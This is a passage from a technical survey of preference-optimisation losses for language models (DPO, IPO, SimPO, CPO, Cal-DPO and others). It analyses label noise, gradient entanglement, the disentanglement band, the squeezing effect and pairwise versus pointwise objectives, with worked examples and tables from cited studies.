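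However, a large weight on wrong labels need not reverse what the model learns. Suppose 20% of the labels are flipped in a set of nearly identical pairs, and M is the margin in the true direction. Training settles where the gradients from the correct and flipped pairs cancel, which requires 0.8 d(M) = 0.2 d(−M), where d(M) is the common weight. At β = 0.1, the flipped labels lower the solution from 5 to 3 for IPO and from infinity to 13.9 for DPO. The hinge still reaches its threshold of 5. All three losses keep the right preference because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones. This protection is weaker with real data, because a prompt may appear only once and a model can memorise the wrong label.

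Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much wrong labels harm training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They used a separate reward model to compare the resulting models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

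| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Both rDPO and cDPO use the true flip rate ε, but rDPO improves on DPO's win rate and cDPO lowers it. Their weight curves suggest why. cDPO smooths the labels, which gives a weight of β(σ(−βM) − ε), so it lowers DPO's whole curve by a constant. rDPO corrects the loss so that its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. Its weight is β(σ(−βM) + ε/(1 − 2ε)), which raises the curve by a constant. As an example, assume 20% of pairs are flipped and the scaled margin βM is −1 for flipped pairs and +1 for correct ones. The flipped pairs then hold 31% of the total weight under rDPO, 40% under DPO and 66% under cDPO, which matches the order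 of the win rates from highest to lowest.

The weighting curve cannot explain all of the damage from flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues used β = 0.01, at which DPO's weight is only about 10% larger at a margin of −10 than at +10. Unless margins grow into the tens or hundreds, all pairs get nearly the same weight, and a flipped pair does harm because it trains the model toward the wrong response.

The last two methods in the table are meant to correct individual pairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) standardises each pair's margin against recent batches and treats a strongly negative value as evidence of a flipped label. Its loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the labels swapped, and a term for ties that discourages large margins. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each pair. A reliability of 1 leaves DPO's weight unchanged, 0.5 removes the pair, and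 anything lower reverses the pair's direction.

Both methods kept their win rates as the flips increased, but finding the flipped pairs may not be the main reason. With 30% of pairs flipped, 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on those pairs, the same share that random placement would give. RW-DPO's share was higher, at 51%. Yet the two methods performed about equally well, and both beat ordinary DPO even without added flips. Some of that advantage could come from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or from a general benefit of softening DPO's push.

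### Difficulty and usefulness

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) noted in *Learning Where It Matters* that a pair with a low margin may be an informative hard example or the product of a noisy label or a length bias, and that losses based on the margin make large updates in both cases. Their method, GAPO, instead measures how much a pair's margin falls when the model's parameters move slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin. It gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall sharply.

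On Mistral-7B without added label flips, GAPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 35.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 32.1% for SimPO. With 20% of labels flipped, the figures were 27.8% and 25.1%. GAPO was better in both cases, but its win rate fell slightly more than SimPO's (7.9 points against 7.0), so this comparison doesn't show that GAPO is especially robust to label noise.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, varied the difficulty of the data itself. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. The chosen responses were always verified answers from a stronger model. The rejected responses were verified as wrong and came either from the model being trained or from a smaller one. The model's own failures are often near misses, but the smaller model's failures gave better results in all 18 configurations. For the 14B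 model, the share of sampled programs that passed their tests rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when rejected responses from a 1B model replaced its own.

DPO gives all of these pairs the same starting weight, so the advantage must come from the likelihood gradients themselves. Selecting the candidates least likely under the reference model also helped, which suggests that near misses share too much with the correct answer to provide a useful contrast.

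### Gradient-Gated DPO

DPO gives two pairs with the same margin the same push, even if one rejected response is still plausible and the other has almost vanished. Mouiche and Bahi argue that pushing down a response of the second kind teaches the model little and can drain probability from other reasonable responses. Their method multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate g:

L = −log σ(β(r_w − g r_l)), with g = σ(50(s − τ))

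In one version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities and τ is 0.10. In the other, s is their tenth percentile and τ is 0.005. The gate is near 1 for a rejected response with s well above τ and falls as s drops. Differentiation treats g as a constant, which gives

d_w = βσ(−β(r_w − g r_l)) and d_l = g d_w

The gate sets the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's weight to 1/g. It also slows the growth of the margin inside the sigmoid, so the chosen response keeps a larger weight for longer. For the pair with log-ratios of −4 and −14, DPO at β = 0.1 gives both responses a weight of 0.027. If the rejected response's mean token probability is 0.05, g is 0.076, and the weights become 0.057 for the chosen response and 0.004 for the rejected one. The tenth-percentile version is much milder because s cannot fall below zero, which keeps g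 from dropping below 0.44.

Mouiche and Bahi trained four models on about 5,000 pairs for five or six epochs. The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. "Unrelated" refers to off-topic and scrambled text.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
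| Gated DPO, mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating raised the chosen response's likelihood in all eight combinations of model and dataset. But Cal-DPO achieved nearly the same result on Pythia without a gate, and on LLaMA-7B there was little to fix, since ordinary DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by only 0.06. The size of DPO's effect is also uncertain, because in a sensitivity analysis with the same model, data and stated training budget, the change was −4.84 instead of −11.90.

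Evidence that the gate improves answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged which of two responses was closer to a reference answer, on 30 prompts. Gated versions won all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. With so few prompts, the standard error of each rate is about 9 points, and the comparisons reuse the same prompts. Two runs over 30 prompts would produce 60 judgements, and without ties, neither 52.0% nor 68.7% is a possible win rate from 60 judgements. Many of the small models' responses, gated or not, became repetitive.

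### Reward gaps and policy gradients

A preference label records which response is better and omits by how much. Policy-gradient methods, the standard reinforcement learning approach, do use the amount. The gradient of the expected reward is E[R s], where s is the likelihood gradient of a response that the model has just sampled. The average of s over the model's own samples is zero, so for two independent samples the same gradient equals

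½ E[(R_1 − R_2)(s_1 − s_2)]

If y_w is the better sample in a pair and y_l is the other, both have the same weight, d_w = d_l = ½(R_w − R_l). Adding RLHF's KL penalty changes the weight to ½(R_w − R_l − βM), which is linear in the margin M. If the reward gap R_w − R_l is ½ for every pair, this weight is proportional to IPO's.

Without the penalty, the weight doesn't shrink as the margin grows, similar to the unlikelihood baseline. But a policy gradient trains on responses sampled from the current model, so a bad response appears less often as it becomes less likely. In a fixed dataset, it appears just as often, so the loss itself has to reduce the response's weight.

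Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, multiply each pair's loss by 1 + λΔ/Δ_mean, where Δ is the pair's reward gap, Δ_mean is the batch average and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the factor is about 1 for a near tie and 4 for a gap three times the average. They report consistent gains over the unweighted loss, but their models solve routing and knapsack problems, for which a program can compute the exact reward. They also prove that closer weights bring the update closer to a policy gradient, assuming that the pairs come from the current model, but they state that this does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

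For language models, the reward gap has to be estimated from ratings or a reward model, and the estimate can be wrong. If the estimate is good, weighting pairs by the gap also helps with label noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers choose the worse response 47% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only 5% of the time when it is 3. Weighting by the gap therefore reduces the influence of the pairs whose labels are least reliable. DPO instead gives a pair more weight the more the model disagrees with its label, whatever the reason.

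## When chosen and rejected likelihoods rise or fall together

In many DPO runs, the chosen response's likelihood falls even though its positive weight pushes it up. Both responses' likelihoods depend on the same model parameters, so the part of a step that makes the rejected response less likely also changes the likelihood of the chosen one. The size of that change depends on how much the two likelihood gradients overlap.

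### The change in each likelihood

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by η(d_w s_w − d_l s_l). For a small step, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

Δz_w ≈ η(d_w ‖s_w‖² − d_l ⟨s_w, s_l⟩)

Δz_l ≈ η(d_w ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l ‖s_l‖²)

Here ‖s‖ is the length, or norm, of a gradient, and the inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In the first line, d_w ‖s_w‖² is the increase in the chosen response's likelihood from its own gradient, and the other term is the effect of lowering the rejected response's likelihood. Yuan and colleagues named this mutual dependence "gradient entanglement". The inner product is usually positive during fine-tuning, so lowering the rejected response's likelihood usually pulls the chosen response's likelihood down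 too.

Under DPO both weights equal the same number d. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Δ(z_w − z_l) ≈ ηd ‖s_w − s_l‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the margin grows at every such step. The individual likelihoods have no such guarantee. Yuan and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen likelihood rises and the rejected one falls.
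- If it lies between them and ‖s_w‖² is the smaller, both likelihoods fall, the rejected one further.
- If it lies between them and ‖s_l‖² is the smaller, both likelihoods rise, the chosen one further.

The inner product can never exceed the larger of the two squared lengths, so the chosen likelihood cannot fall while the rejected one rises.

DPO therefore lowers both likelihoods when the cosine between the gradients exceeds ‖s_w‖/‖s_l‖. If the gradients have equal lengths, DPO raises the chosen likelihood and lowers the rejected one unless the gradients are identical. If the lengths differ, only the likelihood of the response with the shorter gradient can move in the wrong direction, and in practice that is often the chosen response.

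Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, explain the falling chosen likelihood differently. The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen response. This is correct, but it only shows that the loss can approach its minimum whether the chosen response's probability falls or rises. The gradients determine which happens. They also argue that the derivative with respect to the rejected probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, but this depends on the choice of coordinates, as Feng and colleagues' argument did.

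### The disentanglement band

A loss with unequal weights can change the outcome. Setting each of the two changes to zero gives the limits. If both weights and the cosine ρ are positive, the chosen likelihood does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

ρ ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖

Chen and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band. Below it, both likelihoods fall. Above it, both rise.

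Suppose the chosen gradient has length 2, the rejected gradient has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is then 4.8, and the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. The table shows the changes for d_l = 1, in units of η.

| Weight ratio | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.8 | −4.2 | +3.4 |
| 1.5 | +1.2 | −1.8 | +3.0 |
| 2 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +2.6 |
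| 6 | +19.2 | +19.8 | −0.6 |

Chen and colleagues describe the region above the band as one where the chosen likelihood rises faster. The last row is an exception, because above a ratio of 5.25 the rejected likelihood in this example rises faster and the margin shrinks. SFT on the chosen response is the extreme case, since its rejected weight is zero. With d_w = 1, it raises the chosen log-probability by 4 and the rejected one by 4.8. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that SFT on good responses also made worse ones more likely.

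The band's upper limit is 1/ρ² times its lower limit, so its relative width depends only on the cosine. With the same gradient lengths and a cosine of 0.3, the band would run from 0.45 to 5, which includes DPO's ratio of 1. At a cosine of 0.95, it would run only from 1.43 to 1.58, and few losses would fall inside it except by luck.

For a very small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair, the band is a rearrangement of the two formulas above, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can test whether this one-pair calculation also describes a training run with thousands of pairs.

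### Predictions for particular losses

DPO and R-DPO, a variant that corrects for differences in response length inside the sigmoid, have a weight ratio of 1. They should lower both likelihoods when the rejected gradient has a large enough norm and overlaps enough with the chosen gradient.

An SFT term, whether in CPO or added to DPO, raises only the chosen weight. Cho and colleagues note that with the common settings of β = 0.1 and an SFT coefficient of 1, the SFT term contributes at least ten times as much to the chosen weight as the DPO term. The ratio of chosen to rejected weight is then at least 11. It is 21 when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. Such a ratio would be far above the band in the example, so the chosen likelihood should rise, and the rejected one may rise with it.

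DPOP (DPO-Positive) subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

L = −log σ(β(r_w − r_l − λ max(0, −r_w)))

Differentiating the DPOP loss gives a chosen-to-rejected weight ratio of 1 + λ when the chosen log-ratio is negative and 1 when it is positive. The penalty should therefore stop the chosen likelihood from falling below its reference value. Above that value, DPOP is identical to DPO and does not encourage a further rise.

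SimPO's ratio is the rejected length divided by the chosen length, n_l/n_w. If gradient norms grew in proportion to response lengths, this ratio would be exactly in the middle of the band. If they grow more slowly, SimPO overcorrects. When the responses are equally long, SimPO makes no correction, even if their gradient norms differ for some other reason.

SPPO (self-play preference optimization) pulls the chosen score towards a large target, 1/β, and the rejected score towards −1/β. Yuan and colleagues analyse it with plain log-probabilities as scores, so the ratio is (1/β − z_w)/(1/β + z_l). With 1/β = 1,000 and log-probabilities of −120 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one, the ratio is 1.24, just inside the band in the example. With log-ratios as scores, the ratio would start at 1. For KTO, the ratio depends on the settings λ_w and λ_l, so the analysis gives no general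 prediction.

### Observed likelihood curves

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass over comparisons of TL;DR summaries, without SFT beforehand. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and they measured likelihoods on evaluation pairs. The table covers the losses for which they describe a clear trend. RRHF, like SLiC-HF, combines a hinge loss with an SFT term. The version of IPO in the table averages log-probabilities over tokens, so it has the same ratio as SimPO.

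| Loss | Weight ratio | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO | 1 | both fall, rejected further |
| SPPO | above 1 | chosen rises, rejected falls |
| CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF | raised by an SFT term | chosen rises |
| DPOP | 1 + λ below the reference, 1 above it | chosen rises |
| SimPO, IPO | n_l/n_w | both averages per token fall |

Under every loss, the chosen and rejected likelihoods also rose and fell together from step to step. Both can increase in practice too, as they did in one of the paper's TL;DR runs, especially near the end.

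The trends agree with the analysis, but some of them are weak evidence for it. Almost any theory would predict that the chosen response's likelihood rises when the loss includes a term rewarding it. SimPO's condition allows either outcome, depending on the gradients, so a fall in both likelihoods is also weak confirmation. The results for DPO and R-DPO are more informative, because each loss appears to push the chosen response's likelihood up.

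Cho and colleagues obtained similar curves in a very different setting. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses. DPOP raised the chosen likelihood and lowered the rejected one. DPO with an SFT term did the same, with the chosen response's probability approaching 100% and the rejected response's approaching zero.

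The rejected likelihood fell even at a ratio of 11 or more, where it might have been expected to rise. A likely reason is that the band moves, because a response's likelihood gradient shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 1. If the chosen gradient in the worked example shrank from 2 to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the band would run from 24 to 37.5. After 100 passes over a few hundred pairs, a model has memorised many of the chosen responses, so staying in the band may require a large ratio.

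In a toy problem with four prompts and four possible responses to each, DPOP kept the probabilities of the chosen responses from falling but hardly raised them, as expected from its ratio. For one prompt, the chosen response ended with almost the same probability as under the reference model.

Cho and colleagues' own loss, BDPO (bounded DPO), replaces the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture: λ times the model's probability plus 1 − λ times the reference model's. Differentiating gives a weight ratio of

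1 + ((1 − λ)/λ) exp(−r_l)

With λ = 0.5, the ratio is 2 at the start and about 21 once the rejected log-ratio has fallen to −3, so the loss almost stops pushing down a rejected response whose probability is already close to zero. For a dataset with a single pair, the chosen response's probability provably never drops below 1 − λ times its reference value, provided that every step lowers the loss. In the Qwen run, BDPO raised the chosen likelihood, lowered the rejected one, and kept the model closer to the reference than the SFT term did.

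### Measuring the band during training

None of these curves shows whether the weight ratio was inside the band at the time. Chen and colleagues tracked both while training four models, from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback.

On Pythia-410M, the ratios of DPO and IPO repeatedly fell below the band, and both likelihoods fell. DPO's ratio never changes, so it left the band only because the band moved. CPO's ratio was often at or above the upper limit, even though a small cosine made its band wide, and both likelihoods rose. SimPO's ratio stayed closer to the band, and its results were mixed. On Mistral-7B, DIL-BCE's ratio stayed near the middle of the band, and the chosen likelihood held up while the rejected one fell.

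The joint falls in chosen and rejected likelihoods under DPO, IPO and SimPO were more pronounced on Pythia-2.8B than on the smaller model. Chen and colleagues present this as an effect of scale, but they also trained the larger model with a learning rate about 170 times as high and updated only its adapter weights, whereas they trained all of the smaller model's parameters. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of scale from the effects of these training differences.

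Chen and colleagues class pointwise losses as "disentangled", and in their runs these losses separated the likelihoods more often than margin-based ones did. DDRO on Pythia-2.8B was an exception. Its ratio left the band and its likelihoods did not separate as intended, so the band was a better predictor of this result than the label. DDRO's ratio can easily leave the band because it equals 2exp(−r_l) − 1, which reaches about 39 when the rejected log-ratio, r_l, falls to −3.

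### Where the calculation fails

A result from Yuan and colleagues' own experiments with GPT-2 small is harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained the model with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen likelihood rose when the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both responses ended with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and fell further when the shared ending was longer. The cosine between the gradients was positive for both endings and larger for the longer one, which fits the idea of entanglement.

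But the measured inner product was always small enough that, by the condition for DPO, the chosen likelihood should have risen in both cases where it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose, since it ignores the curvature of the log-probability over a step of finite size.

Two other omissions could matter as much. The first is the influence of other pairs. In a single pass over a dataset, each pair contributes to only one step, shared with the rest of its batch, and all other changes in its likelihoods come from steps on other pairs. Evaluation pairs never contribute to a step. The curves therefore depend mostly on inner products between gradients from different pairs, which the band leaves out. This influence could be strong in the sentiment task, because "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response for a cheerful tweet and the rejected one for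 a gloomy tweet. Each step on a gloomy tweet trains the model against the response that is correct for a cheerful one.

The analysis also omits the optimizer. Adam's rescaling changes the lengths of the likelihood gradients and the angle between them, so a ratio inside the band for plain gradient descent can be outside the band for Adam's actual step.

The band is thus better for explaining broad trends than for predicting individual steps. It depends on the right quantities, which are the ratio of the weights, the ratio of the gradient lengths and the cosine, but its limits are approximate for any real run.

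### Reward calibration

The middle of the band, on a logarithmic scale, is ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖. From there, the ratio can grow or shrink by the same factor before it leaves the band. At this ratio, the chosen log-probability changes by ηd_l ‖s_w‖ ‖s_l‖(1 − ρ) and the rejected one by −ηd_l ‖s_l‖²(1 − ρ), so the chosen one rises and the rejected one falls whenever the cosine ρ is below 1.

Chen and colleagues designed reward calibration to hold the ratio at this value under any base loss. The method computes a factor

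a = √( (‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖) / (d_w/d_l) )

and then multiplies the chosen weight by a and divides the rejected weight by a. The new ratio is a² times the old one, which is the target. In the worked example, a is √1.5, or 1.22. If DPO gives both responses a weight of 0.027, calibration changes the weights to 0.033 and 0.022. The value of the loss stays the same, because the method rescales only the gradients that flow back through the two log-probabilities.

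Yuan and colleagues had already suggested dividing each likelihood gradient by its own length, which produces the same ratio. Chen and colleagues add a way to apply the idea with less compute. Exact gradient lengths would take a full extra backward pass, so they use only the output layer, or the last adapter layers when the rest of the model is frozen. On Mistral-7B, the resulting band closely matched the one calculated from all trainable parameters. They also smooth the logarithms of the weights and lengths with moving averages, and limit the correction according to the current cosine. The calculation assumes positive weights, but IPO's weights are no longer positive once a pair exceeds its target margin.

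If calibration were exact for every pair, the losses would no longer differ in their weight ratio. Calibrated DPO and calibrated CPO would produce updates in the same direction for a given pair at a given moment, differing only in size. With moving averages, this is only approximately true.

In most runs, calibration moved the ratio closer to the middle of the band, and the rejected likelihood more often fell without the chosen one falling too. Calibration's effects on benchmark scores ranged from large gains to small losses. With calibrated CPO on Mistral-7B, the ratio stayed mostly inside the band, but both likelihoods still fell together for short periods. Chen and colleagues reply that the band condition applies to a single moment and does not guarantee steady progress over a run. This does not fully explain the joint falls, because a ratio inside the band should rule one out at that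 moment. More plausible explanations are the effects of other pairs, the optimizer, and the use of approximate gradient lengths.

### The squeezing effect

When both likelihoods fall, the probability has to go to other responses. The first-order formula also applies to any third response y with likelihood gradient s_y, for which the change is η(d_w ⟨s_y, s_w⟩ − d_l ⟨s_y, s_l⟩). Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when the second term pushes down an already improbable response, probability moves to whatever is most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect.

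The cause lies in the softmax function, with which a language model turns a list of numbers, the logits, into probabilities for the next token. Token i gets the probability p_i = exp(u_i)/Σ exp(u_j), where u_i is its logit. Suppose training pushes down the log-probability of a rejected token l by gradient descent on the logits, with a strength c equal to the learning rate times the weight. The rejected token's logit falls by c(1 − p_l). Every other logit rises by cp_i, so the most probable token gets the largest boost. Once the probabilities again sum to 1, the change for any token other than l is

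Δ log p_i ≈ c(p_i + p_l − S), where S = Σ p_j²

A token's probability rises only if it exceeds S − p_l. If one token has most of the probability, S is large and only that token passes the threshold.

The table gives an example with four tokens and c = 0.1. It compares pushing down token D, which is already improbable, with pushing down token B.

| Token | Probability | Change when D is rejected | Change when B is rejected |
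|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.0117 | +0.0229 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.0076 | −0.0205 |
| C | 0.04 | −0.0025 | −0.0019 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.0016 | −0.0005 |

About 90% of the probability A gains comes from B when B is the rejected token. When D is the rejected token, only 14% comes from D, and the rest comes from B and C, which nobody rejected. Training against D therefore makes B less likely, even if B is the token labellers would prefer.

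This is closely related to gradient entanglement. The inner product between the gradients of tokens i and l with respect to the logits is S − p_i − p_l, so the formula above is −c times that inner product. In a peaked distribution, two improbable tokens have a positive inner product, so they fall together. The dominant token has a negative inner product with the rejected one, so it rises.

DPO, however, also pushes the chosen response up while it pushes the rejected one down. If both pushes act on the same next-token distribution with equal weights, the terms in p_i cancel and the squeezing disappears. The squeezing can return after the two responses diverge, because the later tokens of the rejected response then follow different text from those of the chosen one and have no matching push up.

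To look for the effect in full models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, and several kinds of unrelated text. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely. The likelihood of the rephrased chosen responses fell more slowly than that of the rephrased rejected ones, so the model learned something about the preference that carried over to new wordings.

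The rephrasings matter because the chosen and rejected responses themselves hold almost no probability. A log-probability of −120 is a probability of about 10^−52, so lowering the probability of that response alone frees almost none for other responses. Cho and colleagues found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses declined under DPO, but their measurement does not show how far the decline spreads to other responses. Ren and Sutherland's results suggest that it extends to responses similar to either one.

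Ren and Sutherland also measured where the probability went. At each position of the chosen response, they took the token that the model considered most likely given the chosen tokens before it, so these top tokens do not together form a response that the model would write. Their summed log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself from −130 to −90. The model's predictions therefore became much more peaked under DPO, and since the chosen response became less likely at the same time, the gains went largely to other tokens. They suggest that this concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training.

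*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that squeezing should grow stronger late in DPO training, when the rejected responses have become very improbable. DPO's falling weight counteracts this, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, argues that the weight often does not fall far enough for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. This is plausible because, at β = 0.1 and a margin of 10, DPO still applies more than half of its initial weight.

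Ren and Sutherland tested this explanation by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began to push them down. As predicted, the other responses then fell more slowly, and the log-probability of the top tokens dropped sharply at the start of DPO and rose more slowly afterwards. The same mechanism may be one reason DPO often works better on responses sampled from the current model. Such responses tend to be fairly probable already, so pushing one down reduces the probability of the alternatives less.

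## Pairwise and pointwise objectives

DPO's weights on the chosen and rejected responses stay equal because it compares the two responses. DIL-BCE evaluates each response separately, so its weights can become unequal. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the choice between a pairwise and a pointwise objective affects the quality of the trained model more than the choice of response score does.

### Definitions and the effect of a shift

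A pairwise objective has the form

L = φ(r_w − r_l)

and a pointwise objective has the form

L = ψ_w(r_w) + ψ_l(r_l)

where φ, ψ_w and ψ_l are differentiable functions of a single number. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO without its SFT term are pairwise. DIL-BCE, APO-Zero and ASFT are pointwise.

Adding the same constant c to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, because (r_w + c) − (r_l + c) = r_w − r_l. This holds for each pair separately, so it also holds for any number of pairs from the same prompt. Conversely, any shift-invariant loss is pairwise, because setting c = −r_l gives L(r_w, r_l) = L(r_w − r_l, 0), which depends only on the difference between the scores.

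A pointwise loss changes at the rate ψ_w′(r_w) + ψ_l′(r_l) as c grows from zero. This sum can be zero for particular scores, but the form of the loss doesn't force it to be. Gorbatovski and colleagues add up such derivatives over all the responses to a prompt and call the result the total score gradient. Its negative, the net push, measures how strongly gradient descent would move the scores up or down together if it could adjust them directly. When the score is a log-ratio, the net push on a pair is d_w − d_l. SimPO has unequal weights but no net push, because its weights differ only through the response lengths by which it divides log-probabilities to get scores.

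With β = 1, the pointwise logistic loss is −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), and its net push on the two scores is 1 − σ(r_w) − σ(r_l). When the chosen response scores 1 and the rejected response scores −1, the net push is 1 − 0.73 − 0.27 = 0. When they score 3 and 1, it is 1 − 0.95 − 0.73 = −0.68, which is downward. The margin is 2 in both cases, so DPO's loss at β = 1 stays at 0.13, while the pointwise loss rises from 0.63 to 1.36. For any fixed margin, this pointwise loss is lowest when the two scores average zero.

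The table gives the net push for several losses at β = 1. Each column heading shows the chosen score and then the rejected score. A positive number means an upward push.

| Loss | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | −1, −3 | 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointwise logistic | 0 | −0.68 | +0.68 | −0.68 |
| APO-Zero | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| NCA | −0.23 | −0.79 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| Cal-DPO | 0 | −8 | +8 | −8 |
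| DPO with an SFT term, λ = 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

APO-Zero pushes up the average score of the pair in the last column even though both scores are already positive. Its weight is largest for scores near zero, and the chosen response's score is closer to zero because the pair is wrongly ordered. So a pointwise loss doesn't always pull the average score towards zero.

### Losses that fit neither class neatly

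*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) treats shift invariance as a defect because it lets the chosen response keep losing probability as long as the margin grows. To prevent this, it adds two squared terms to DPO's logistic comparison.

Gorbatovski and colleagues file Cal-DPO as pointwise, but by their own definition it is neither, since the logistic comparison does not split into separate terms. The squared terms can be rearranged:

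(r_w − 1/(2β))² + (r_l + 1/(2β))² = ½(M − 1/β)² + ½(r_w + r_l)²

The right-hand side is an IPO-style loss with a target margin of 1/β, plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. Only the penalty changes when both scores shift by the same amount, and it produces a downward push of 2(r_w + r_l). Lowering a coefficient on the penalty from 1 to 0 would gradually turn Cal-DPO into a pairwise loss.

NCA uses the chosen score twice, but both uses belong to ψ_w, so it is pointwise. It is derived from the task of guessing whether the optimal model or the starting model produced a given response. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* uses every response in the data as an example from the starting model, and the high-reward ones also as examples from the optimal model. With one preference pair, each response therefore gets a weight of 1/2 as an example from the starting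 model, and the chosen response also gets a weight of 1 as an example from the optimal model. A related loss, InfoNCA, comes from the task described earlier, picking the optimal model's response out of a batch, and reduces to DPO for a preference pair.

The same paper shows that InfoNCA determines the optimal score for each response only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, because its loss is shift-invariant. NCA also determines the constant.

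KTO compares each response with a baseline. The paper *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO the same way, with the rejected response supplying the baseline for the chosen one. KTO's own baseline is an average log-ratio over the model's outputs. If KTO computed that average exactly for each prompt, adding c to the scores of all responses to a prompt would also raise the baseline by c, and the loss would not change.

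In practice, as *SLIME* (2026) explains, KTO estimates the baseline from mismatched outputs within a training batch, so all the examples in the batch share it. Raising the scores for one prompt therefore changes the loss, but raising every score in the batch also raises the baseline. This makes KTO pointwise for a single prompt but nearly shift-invariant for the whole batch.

DPO with an added SFT term combines a pairwise part with a pointwise one. Its net push is λ regardless of the scores, so the push does not stop at any target. Chen and colleagues allow such a term in the margin-based class that they call "entangled", which is why that class includes CPO and SLiC-HF as well as DPO. But measured by net push at the reference model, this loss with λ = 1 is much further from DPO than NCA or APO-Zero, whose net push there is zero, the same as DPO's.

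### A matter of degree

Although the definitions are exact, a loss can nearly satisfy both. If a loss is both pairwise and pointwise, differentiating it with respect to r_w and then r_l gives −φ″ = 0, so φ must be a straight line, as it is for the unlikelihood baseline with α = 1. A pointwise loss that is nearly linear over the range of scores it is applied to will therefore behave much like a pairwise one.

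β controls how straight the curve is. Suppose a pair has log-ratios of −100 and −200. At β = 0.1, APO-Zero's chosen weight is about 22,000 times its rejected weight. At β = 0.003, the best setting that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the weight ratio is only 1.07. NCA and Cal-DPO both did best at β = 0.0003 on that model, where their ratios for this pair would be 1.08 and 1.20.

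ASFT uses log-odds, but its best setting has a similar effect. If the length-normalized probabilities of the two responses are 0.4 and 0.3, the gradients on their scores at β = 0.1 differ in magnitude by about 7%.

So the pointwise losses in the final comparison were probably closer to pairwise losses than you would expect from their formulas. A small imbalance can still add up over hundreds of steps, and it would be larger if the log-ratios were further from zero. Even so, these figures make it harder to attribute the whole difference in quality to the net push.

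### The prompt-bias hypothesis

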